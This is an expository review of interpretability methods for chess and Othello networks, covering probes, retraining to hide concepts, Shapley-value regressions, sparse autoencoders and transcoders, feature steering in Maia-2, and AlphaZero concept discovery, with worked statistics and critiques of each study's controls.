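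The network trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the network trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. Hiding the rook pair made little difference to the value of the second rook. The first two errors may have occurred because a network without the relevant examples values the second piece about as much as the first. That would be too little for bishops, which complement each other by covering both colours, and too much for knights. Whatever the cause, the errors concern the hidden concept, so general damage to the network is a less likely explanation for the lost games.

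Removing positions also removes other knowledge, though. In the Exchange Variation of the Ruy Lopez, White gives up a bishop for a knight on move four, which leaves Black with the bishop pair and doubled pawns. A network trained without such positions also misses examples of doubled pawns. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed valuable concepts that tend to accompany the hidden one. A closer control would skip the same number of positions from the same phase of the game, with similar pawn structures but no bishop-pair advantage.

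The experiment also compares two different networks, so it can't show how the regular network would play without information about the bishop pair in its activations. Pálsson and Björnsson call their method "amnesic-like" after amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed information from the activations of trained language models. Doing the same to the regular Stockfish network and then playing games would test both whether that agent uses the concept and how much the concept matters to its play.

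### Does a good probe score predict importance?

Retraining gave Pálsson and Björnsson an independent measure of importance, so they could check whether probes would have predicted it. Using a million positions from Lichess, they fitted three kinds of probe to the activations after the second layer of the regular network, the restricted networks and an untrained network. One probe was linear (ridge regression), one used decision trees, and one was a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

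Probes were most accurate for the queen advantage and least accurate for the dark-square pawns, in line with the Elo losses. But ranking the concepts by probe accuracy would have made the bishop pair and the knight pair seem about equally important.

The table below shows how well three measures tracked the Elo losses across the six concepts. The first number is the correlation. The number in brackets is the average error, in Elo, from leaving out each concept in turn and predicting its loss with a straight line fitted to the other five.

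| Probe | Accuracy on regular network | Drop from regular to restricted network | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.61) | 0.83 (5.68) | 0.64 (10.48) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.77) | 0.87 (5.83) | 0.67 (10.15) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.84) | 0.92 (3.68) | 0.72 (8.90) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that probe accuracy is only moderately correlated with importance and that the neural probe's drop in accuracy is a far better guide. The errors in brackets suggest that plain accuracy is an even weaker guide than they conclude. Guessing each concept's Elo loss as the average of the other five, without using the probes, gives an average error of 10.2 Elo. Using the linear probe's accuracy reduces that error by only 0.6 Elo.

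Six concepts are very few for a correlation, however. The usual approximation transforms a correlation $r$ into $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ data points. For $r = 0.69$ and $n = 6$, the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(0.848 \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{3}}\right) = (-0.28,\ 0.96).$$

The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relation between linear probe accuracy and importance to an almost perfect one. For the neural probe's drop, the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99. A positive relation is likely, but 0.92 is the highest of nine correlations, and picking the highest tends to overstate the relation. The intervals for 0.69 and 0.92 overlap so much that the ranking of the methods is also uncertain.

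The drop in accuracy also has an advantage over the other measures because it comes from the same retrained networks as the Elo loss. If hiding a concept changes a network a lot, the network will tend both to encode the concept less clearly and to play worse. Probe accuracy fell noticeably in the restricted networks for the queen advantage and the bishop pair. It stayed about the same for the less important concepts, so a probe can read a concept from a network that was trained without any examples of it.

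A researcher who wants to use the drop as a guide first has to train the restricted network, and can then measure its strength by letting it play. Probing takes less computation than playing 9,000 games, but the training is often the main obstacle. Stockfish's network is small and learns from a fixed dataset, whereas Pálsson cites an estimate that AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to reach full strength. Hiding six concepts would mean repeating that training six times. For agents like AlphaZero, Pálsson and Björnsson suggest looking for ways to restrict a model without retraining it.

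Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network slightly lowered the correlations, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that this baseline did not help in their domain. But they tested only whether it helps to predict importance, and training may make a concept easier to read even if the concept hardly affects the engine's results.

### Information that a linear probe missed

The neural probe did best on all three measures in the correlation table. Pálsson and Björnsson suspected that a linear probe may miss information when a network squeezes it into few activations. To test this, they needed a network that was sure to contain the information, so they built an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it.

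The input was 768 binary values, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The first half of the autoencoder reduced these to 32 numbers, and the second half rebuilt the board from only those 32 numbers. Anything a probe can read from the rebuilt board must therefore have passed through them.

After each round of training, they probed both the rebuilt board and the 32 numbers for whether White had a queen and whether White had a queen on d1, its starting square. On the rebuilt board, probe accuracy kept rising or had already reached 100%. On the 32 numbers, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell. Someone using only that probe would have concluded that the autoencoder was losing information about the queen, when it was getting better at preserving it. The neural probe's accuracy followed the real trend much more closely.

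The trained autoencoder reconstructed its input with 99.73% accuracy. If that figure counts all 768 entries, the reconstruction was less accurate than it sounds. About two entries per board were wrong, and an autoencoder that always output an empty board would score at least 95.8%, because no position has more than 32 pieces. This doesn't weaken the argument about the queen, since the probes could recover both facts from the reconstructed board.

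Pálsson connects this result to AlphaZero, where some of Stockfish's terms were harder to read with linear probes in later layers. In the autoencoder, the information a neural probe could read increased while the part a linear probe could read declined, and the same may have happened in AlphaZero. But the autoencoder had to compress its input to a twenty-fourth of its size, whereas AlphaZero's layers are wider than its input. The experiment therefore shows that a falling linear score can be misleading, but it doesn't establish that this happened in AlphaZero.

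### Predicting the evaluation from concepts

The easier method is to fit a formula that predicts the network's evaluation from concepts. A concept with a large weight in the formula appears to matter to the agent.

McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's value output, first with piece counts and then with six Stockfish terms. They divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Space received a low weight that appeared late in training, and imbalance received a small negative weight. They minimised the absolute error because minimising the squared error systematically gave the pieces too little weight, so the weights depend partly on how the researcher measures error.

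"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" describes its regression results as showing when AlphaZero uses a concept. Material, for example, "begins to be used at 16,000 steps". But the regression involves no intervention, so it shows only that material helps to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from that point on.

Even the sign of a weight can mislead, because when concepts overlap, a regression gives each one only the part that the others don't already explain. Stockfish's imbalance term, which rewards the bishop pair, overlaps with material because both depend on which pieces are on the board. The negative weight on imbalance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero evaluates the bishop pair as a disadvantage.

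Stockfish allowed a more direct comparison because it contained both a neural network and the older hand-written evaluation for several years, until version 16.1 dropped the hand-written one. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) ran both evaluations of Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions and tried to predict each from the 13 terms of the hand-written evaluation.

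The study used Shapley values to divide the credit between overlapping concepts. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it raises $r^2$ when the concepts are added to the regression one at a time, in different orders. For example, material alone might give an $r^2$ of 0.5, mobility alone 0.3, and both together 0.6. Material adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Mobility's is 0.2, and the two values add up to the combined $r^2$ of 0.6.

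| Term of the hand-written evaluation | Shapley value, neural network | Shapley value, hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven other terms together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
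| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The hand-written evaluation is the sum of its terms, so its total has to be 1. The network's total of 0.749 should equal the $r^2$ of the full regression, but the study reports that the 13 terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. The two results can't come from the same fit to the same positions, and the study doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, the terms leave at least a quarter of the variation in the network's evaluation unexplained.

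Among the more important terms, the largest disagreement is over king safety, which contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the hand-written one. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. They conclude that the network assesses king safety better, in a way the hand-written term doesn't capture. A low weight can thus mean that the researcher's definition of a concept is poor, rather than that the network ignores the concept.

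In the same positions, the network recognised some forks and pawn promotions that the hand-written function can find only by searching ahead. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's similar ability to its policy training, in which it learned to predict moves. This network was not trained to predict moves, so policy training can't be the only way to acquire the ability.

### Why a good fit is not enough

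The regression fits the hand-written evaluation perfectly, and it is a faithful explanation because the code adds up these 13 terms. But the regression would fit any other program that returned the same numbers just as well, however that program calculated them.

A concept can even fit the agent's evaluations well when the agent never computes it. For example, a network might evaluate positions only by mobility, the number of moves available to each side. Players with more pieces usually have more moves. If material and mobility had a correlation of 0.9 in the test positions, a regression on material alone would reach an $r^2$ of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Adding mobility to the regression would reveal the mistake, because all the weight would shift to mobility, but the researcher has to think of mobility first. It would also help to test the regression on positions where one side has more material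 and the other has more mobility, because a formula based on material would fail there.

A concept can have a large weight in the agent's evaluation and still matter little to its play. An agent chooses a move by comparing the positions that its moves lead to. If each side has one bishop and the bishops are on opposite colours, they will still be so after almost any legal move. A term for opposite-coloured bishops could therefore change the evaluation a lot without affecting the choice between those moves. It would matter mainly when the agent could enter or leave such a position.

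Rare concepts have the opposite problem. Suppose a certain mating threat occurs in 1% of positions and changes the evaluation by three pawns, while evaluations overall have a standard deviation of three pawns. If it is unrelated to the other concepts, the threat accounts for

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3^2}{3^2} \approx 1\%$$

of the variation, so its Shapley value would be about 0.01, below that of every named term in the table. An agent that missed the threat could still lose every game in which it arose.

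## How are features found without labels checked?

Probes, retraining and regressions all require a concept that a researcher has already defined, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations alone. It learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and people then try to work out what each feature responds to. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to probe for. But a description such as "this feature detects pins" is a guess made after the feature is found, and it needs testing as much as any probe does.

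### How a sparse autoencoder works

Pálsson and Björnsson's autoencoder compressed a board into 32 numbers. A sparse autoencoder instead turns a network's activations into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. It is based on the idea that a network may need to represent far more properties than it has activations. The network can do this by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap, since only a few properties apply to any one position. A single unit then responds to several unrelated properties, which makes it hard to interpret.

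For activations $x$, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those numbers:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to make

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

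Suppose the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). It could rebuild them exactly from the first two directions, with activities of 1.2 and 1.6 and a penalty of $2.8\lambda$, or from the third direction alone, with an activity of 2 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. Training favours the solution with the lower penalty, which uses one feature instead of two.

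This formula doesn't refer to chess, so an autoencoder can reach a low loss with features no chess player would recognise. Researchers therefore have to check the features separately.

### Known board facts as a test

For language models, nobody has a list of the features a good autoencoder should find, but for board games at least part of such a list exists. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this partial list to score more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two networks, Othello-GPT and ChessGPT. ChessGPT has the same eight-layer design as Othello-GPT and was trained to continue the move lists of 16 million human games. Both networks receive only moves, so they must infer where the pieces are. The autoencoders turned the 512 activations after the sixth layer into 4,096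 or 8,192 features.

The researchers first turn each feature into a yes-or-no classifier. It answers "yes" when the feature's activity exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest activity on record for that feature. Their first measure, coverage, looks for the best such classifier for each known fact $g$ in a list $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\text{feature } i \text{ at threshold } t;\; g)$$

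If the best feature for "my knight is on f3" has an $F_1$ of 0.9 and the best feature for "my rook is on a1" has an $F_1$ of 0.3, coverage for these two facts is the average, 0.6.

The second measure, board reconstruction, allows a fact to be spread over many features. In 1,000 games, the researchers look for features with a precision of at least 95% for some fact, which means that the fact is true at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece stands on a square whenever any of the features for that fact is active, and they score the predicted board against the real one:

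$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_t F_1(\text{predicted board } n \text{ at threshold } t;\; \text{real board } n)$$

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by the study's first author, gives an example. When feature 172 of one chess autoencoder was active, a white knight was on f3 in 98% of cases and a black bishop was on g4 in 79%. The figure for the bishop rose to 98% when the feature exceeded half its maximum. At that higher threshold, the feature therefore counts towards both pieces, although it would miss most positions with a knight on f3. Earlier work on Othello-GPT required features to be both precise and complete, and found such features for only 33 of the 192 possible square states.

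The best scores for piece locations were:

| Source of the classifiers | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features clearly depend on what the networks learned, but they lose some of the information that linear probes can recover. The exact size of the loss in chess is uncertain, because another table in the same study gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained network instead of 0.48 and 0.85.

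The published Othello coverage of 0.52 may understate how well the autoencoders do. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring program ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 square states, so no autoencoder can score above 128/192, or 0.67. If the published figure has the same ceiling, the average over the 128 scored states is 0.78. The linear probes' 0.99 must have been calculated differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.52.

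The reconstruction score also depends on which squares are counted. The researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, because a network can guess those from how many moves have been played. An autoencoder on ChessGPT's first layer, where probes find very little about the board, scored 0.01 with this rule and 0.52 without it.

### When a random network does almost as well

The average over piece locations doesn't show a problem with other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues also scored individual properties of the position. Some of their $F_1$ scores for the best single feature and for a linear probe are below.

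| Property, for the player to move | Best feature, trained | Best feature, random weights | Linear probe, trained | Linear probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
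| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Has the bishop pair | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Measured against the random network, the autoencoder does better on queen captures than on the bishop pair, although the first column alone shows a good bishop-pair feature and a mediocre one for queen captures. The random network's best bishop-pair feature is nearly as good as the autoencoder's, but the random network has nothing comparable for queen captures. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such high baselines to the move number and the notation. A random network still passes on information about the length of the move list, which is a good clue to whether both bishops are left.

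The baseline may be high partly because a feature that is always active can earn a high $F_1$, as it can for empty squares. If the player can give check in 35% of positions, such a feature scores 0.52, the same as the random network. The trained network's 0.54 would then be almost no evidence that a feature detects available checks. The probe's jump from 0.19 to 0.93 shows that ChessGPT does encode them, so the autoencoder failed to isolate them.

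The same doubt applies to language models, where researchers often check whether the inputs that activate a feature most strongly have something in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that an automated scoring system gave similar interpretability scores to features from random and trained transformers. A feature that is easy to describe is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the property described.

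Comparing against a random network tests what the trained network contributes. To test what the autoencoder contributes, researchers can keep the trained network and replace the autoencoder with random directions, or remove it. In the blog post's comparison without an autoencoder, Othello-GPT's ordinary neurons did surprisingly well on both measures, although the autoencoders did better. Much of the gap between the trained and random rows for Othello may therefore be due to the network, whose neurons already single out some squares.

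### Writing rules for Leela's features

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied related methods to a 15-layer version of Leela's network. Their modules imitate parts of the network, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's feed-forward part and predicts that part's output through sparse features, and a second kind of module, called Lorsa, does the same for attention. Each module has 16,384 features and keeps only the 30 most active on each square.

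The researchers named each feature by looking at the squares where it was most active and writing a rule that a program could check. They then computed each feature's precision and recall over individual squares, using at most 1,000 activations per feature.

| Rule for the square | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight stands there | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece there | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
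| The player's queen or rook can give check from there | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate in one there | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| It has the same colour as the square of the player's king | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| The policy's favourite move starts there | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

A feature's precision has to be judged against how common the property is. Half the squares on a chessboard are the same colour as the king's, so a feature active on random squares would have 50% precision on that rule. Squares where a queen threatens mate in one are rare, so 67% precision is far more impressive there.

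Low recall is a sign that the description is too broad. The king-colour feature is inactive on over 90% of the squares that fit its rule, so something else must determine when it is active. Lin and colleagues suggest that Leela's features represent narrower concepts than the rules describe. They also note that a strict yes-or-no rule counts weak activity on irrelevant squares as an error.

A rule can also be broader than the feature's name. Lin and colleagues call the third feature in the table a checkmate target, but its rule accepts any check by the queen or a rook. Since every checkmate is a check, the feature's precision for checkmates can't exceed 64.5% and may be much lower.

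The study's table lists rules for 21 of the about 490,000 features in all the modules. The researchers picked these 21 because they could interpret them, and tested the rules on the modules' training data. The table shows that Leela has some features with clear meanings, but it can't show what share of the features are like this.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their active squares were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players also thought the features captured more complex ideas, with averages of 2.25 and 2.54 against 1.45 for neurons. The gap in consistency is large, but the players judged only whether a feature seemed to have a meaning. Features from a copy of Leela with random weights might also seem consistent, as features from random language models did. The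 same players could test this by rating such features.

The modules are also imperfect copies. They account for at least 60% of the variation in the outputs they imitate, so the features may miss up to 40% of what a layer does. It therefore helps to test a feature by changing it inside the real network. In one position, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but Leela gives that move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn there and cancelled the feature for "my own pawn" on g2, it rose to 90.6%. The similarity of these effects strongly supports the feature's label, though only in a single position and for a fact that is already in Leela's input.

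### The best of 16,384

A researcher can also start from a concept and search the features for the best match. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They trained autoencoders on its feed-forward outputs and tracked the AUC of the best feature for each of 93 concepts, 64 of them piece locations. They kept the version with the highest total AUC, which had 16,384 features.

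With that many candidates, some will match a concept by luck. Suppose all the features are independent noise, and the researcher scores them on $m$ positions with the concept and $n$ without it. Each feature's AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

For 100 positions of each kind, $\sigma$ is about 0.041. The highest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best noise feature reaches

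$$0.5 + 4 \times 0.041 \approx 0.66.$$

If a researcher reported only this feature, it would look like a weak detector of, say, king safety. With 5,000 positions of each kind, the best noise feature reaches only about 0.52.

Two properties of real features make a lucky match less likely than in this ideal case. Many features overlap, so 16,384 of them amount to fewer independent attempts. Most are also inactive in most positions, and the resulting ties pull the AUC towards 0.5. A feature active in only two of the 200 positions can't score above 0.51. But positions from the same game resemble each other, so 100 positions may carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, which makes a lucky match more likely.

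The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of games and report its score on another. A noise feature that reached 0.66 on the first set will average 0.5 on the second. Board reconstruction does this, selecting features on one set of 1,000 games and scoring them on a different one. Coverage's formula takes the best feature and threshold on the same positions that it scores. With 8,192 features and ten thresholds, each fact's score is the best from 81,920 classifiers. But the random network's best feature for en passant captures, selected the same way, scored only 0.06, so luck can't account for the trained network's 0.90.

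Choosing the best of only a few candidates inflates its score much less. Cao and colleagues tried their detector of illegal Othello moves on the features of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. With the best kind, the detector had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 on the raw activations. On their 500 pairs of legal and illegal moves, the best of eight equally good detectors would beat the average by about 0.03 through luck alone, less than half of the roughly 0.07 improvement.

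Fresh games don't remove confounders such as the move number, so the comparison with a random network is still necessary.

### Steering Maia-2 with features

Probes found 172 concepts in Maia-2 almost equally well at every rating setting, so Jiao and colleagues wanted to know why the network plays worse at a low one. They collected 1.15 million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. For 71 concepts, they had enough positions where the best move deals with the concept and the blunder ignores it, for example by leaving a threatened piece where it is.

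For each concept, they ranked the features by AUC and multiplied the activity of the top few by a factor between 2 and 20. The decoder turned the changed features back into activations, which replaced the originals. They chose how many features to change and the factor on training positions, then measured the effect on held-out positions, so a lucky choice of features could not raise the final result.

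At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, but only to 16.3% with randomly chosen features. The share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, but only to 83.8% with random features. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average, so a probe would hardly have detected the change in play.

The random control is weak because it probably changed the activations much less than the real intervention did. Multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero, and most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive in any given position. If 1% of them were active, a random choice of 20 features would include an active one only 18% of the time. The real intervention used the features with the highest AUC, which tend to be active when the concept is present, and every test position contained the concept.

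A fairer control would use features that are equally active in the same positions but unrelated to the concept. If those also raised the share of best moves to 40%, stronger activity in general would explain the result. Jiao and colleagues made a similar comparison when they retrained only the final layer for one concept at a time. On positions for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original network at all but the lowest ratings. This suggests that the improvement from retraining was specific to the concept. It would be easy to test features on positions for other concepts in the same way.

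### Do known facts test the right thing?

Most facts in these tests are about where the pieces are. Leela's input already contains these positions, so a first-layer feature that detects the opponent's knights with perfect precision and recall only repeats the input. The test is harder for ChessGPT and Othello-GPT, which receive only moves, but identifying the board position is still far from identifying a strategy.

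Karvonen and colleagues also defined strategic properties for chess, but most of them concern legal moves or threats that a player can carry out immediately. None covers a weak pawn structure or a long-term plan. The features did poorly on the more tactical properties, scoring 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins. The probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so ChessGPT may not represent forks and pins linearly.

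The measures can also penalise an autoencoder for representing the network faithfully. If a network stores a common arrangement of pieces as one unit, a feature that reflects this will be a poor detector of each piece on its own, and coverage will fall. According to the blog post, nobody knows how high coverage should be, and a perfect autoencoder might score well below 1. A reader of the post suggested that feature 172, with its knight on f3 and bishop on g4, might really detect an opening. The feature would get credit for the two pieces in board reconstruction either way.

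Still, the tests can expose a bad set of features. When a linear probe reads a fact almost perfectly but no combination of features recovers it, the autoencoder has lost information the network encodes. This happens often enough to matter. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of Othello-GPT, with roughly 180 to 260 features active at a time, and the reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A missing feature is poor evidence that the network lacks a concept, because another autoencoder may have a feature for it. A high score on known facts is also no evidence about the thousands of features that match none of those facts.

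## How can a concept that humans do not yet have be checked?

Some of the features that match no known fact could correspond to ideas no chess player has ever had. Nobody can write down the function $c(x)$ for such a concept, so researchers can't label a test set or calculate a probe's accuracy.

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, surprised both Lee and the commentators. McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero for concepts that people already use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

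### A direction from AlphaZero's own search

The method assumes that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's search to find such a direction without labels. From a starting position, the search produces a preferred line of play and rejected lines, which have lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it makes the pieces more active, piece activity should be higher at each step of that line than at the same step of a rejected one.

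Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The method looks for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it sets most weights to zero, much like the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes. Strictly speaking, $v = 0$ also meets these conditions, so a working version needs a margin, such as requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

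Suppose a layer has two activations, and after the first move the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1). With a margin of 1, the smallest suitable vector is (0.5, 0). If the difference after the second move is (−1, 2), that vector no longer works, and the smallest one that meets both conditions is (0.2, 0.6).

Schut and colleagues narrow the choice further by adding rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. Even with several of these branches, a ten-move line gives only a few dozen conditions, while the layer they use most has 16,384 activations. Some vector will therefore nearly always fit, whether or not it is related to why AlphaZero preferred the line.

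AlphaZero may also choose a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases, the researchers reverse the inequality. But this only changes the sign of the solution, so the optimisation can't distinguish a plan to activate the pieces from a plan to stop them becoming passive.

The starting positions come from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues took two versions of the network 75 Elo apart, a gap that gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61%, and kept positions where the two policies favoured different moves. They hoped that the choice of move in these positions would depend on ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

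In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They summarise the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. The tests therefore apply to the vector and the positions it selects, not to the label.

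### Trying the method on known concepts

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, first applied the optimisation to labelled concepts. For these, labelled positions supply the conditions, for example that $v \cdot z$ must be positive when the concept is present. On held-out data, the vectors from layer 19 scored 0.99 for concepts about pieces, 0.76 for Stockfish's terms and 0.92 for strategic concepts illustrated by puzzles.

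The score for pieces is the least informative, because AlphaZero's input already marks every piece. The other two scores show that the optimisation can find directions that carry over to new positions when someone supplies the right labels, but not that a direction fitted to a single search tree, without labels, corresponds to a concept.

The 2023 version also tests whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's play. In concept amplification, the researchers push the activations further along a concept's vector and let the network choose its move. This improved its play on puzzles that matched the concept. Because amplification is an intervention, it provides evidence that the network uses these vectors. The result should still be compared with equally large pushes along other concepts' vectors, because a change that favours bold moves can raise puzzle scores in general. Sandmann and colleagues'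 change to Leela's network seems to have had this effect.

### Can a weaker network learn the concept?

Schut and colleagues first filter new concepts by teachability. They run AlphaZero's search on many other positions and keep those where the concept's vector scores the preferred line above a rejected one at every step. They call these positions the concept's prototypes.

Finding prototypes proves little by itself. If each of ten steps were an independent coin flip, a meaningless vector would pass in one position out of 1,024, and would find almost 100 prototypes among 100,000 positions. In practice it would probably find more, because consecutive positions resemble each other. The researchers therefore check whether the prototypes have enough in common for a weaker network to learn from some of them and do better on the rest:

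1. They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, they choose the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero whose favourite move matches the teacher's in less than 20% of the test positions.
3. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes.
4. They measure how often the two networks favour the same move on the test prototypes.

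If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the policies of the student and the teacher, the measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the favourite moves agree and 0 if they don't.

A weak network can learn something from almost any positions that come with a strong player's moves. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested every student on both the concept's positions and random ones. They show the results for a student from training step 16,000, which improved more on both kinds of test positions when trained on prototypes than when trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the concept's positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000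 steps of self-play.

The comparison with random positions helps to exclude vectors that merely track AlphaZero's evaluation. The search prefers a line because it leads to positions with higher values, so such a vector would meet the conditions in a great many positions. Its prototypes would be a fairly ordinary sample of AlphaZero's games and should teach a student little more than random positions do.

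The results on random test positions are harder to explain. If the prototypes had taught only one specific concept, most of the advantage should have disappeared there. It didn't, which suggests the prototypes are also better chess lessons in general, perhaps because they are harder. A closer control would select positions in the same way but with a meaningless vector. Schut and colleagues included a control with random vectors in the 2023 version, and according to the journal article, a random vector would lead to no improvement. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random positions that the choice of vector matters.

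Schut and colleagues argue that the held-out test set rules out memorisation, but a random split can put positions from one game in both the training and test sets, as in the probe studies. This could favour the prototypes over the random positions, because near-duplicates tend to meet the same vector's conditions and so end up among the same concept's prototypes. As *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out, Schut and colleagues also studied only standard chess, so their results don't show whether the students' gains would carry over to Chess960.

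This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. The journal article gives this figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, and doesn't separate vectors that had no suitable student from vectors whose prototypes failed to teach one, so the percentage doesn't estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach. With so few vectors passing, the survivors could also have passed by chance. If useless vectors had even a 2.4% chance of passing, they could account for all the survivors. Training new students on fresh prototypes of the surviving concepts would test this with little compute.

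### Is the concept missing from human games?

A teachable concept may be one that every grandmaster already knows. To test whether a concept was new, Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for positions from its own games and from grandmaster games. They chose a measure that didn't depend on descriptions, rather than asking experts, because almost any description of a chess idea resembles a familiar one.

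They first measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it contains. From 17,184 positions, the rank at layer 19 was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, in the policy head, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games as evidence that those games contain concepts that human games lack.

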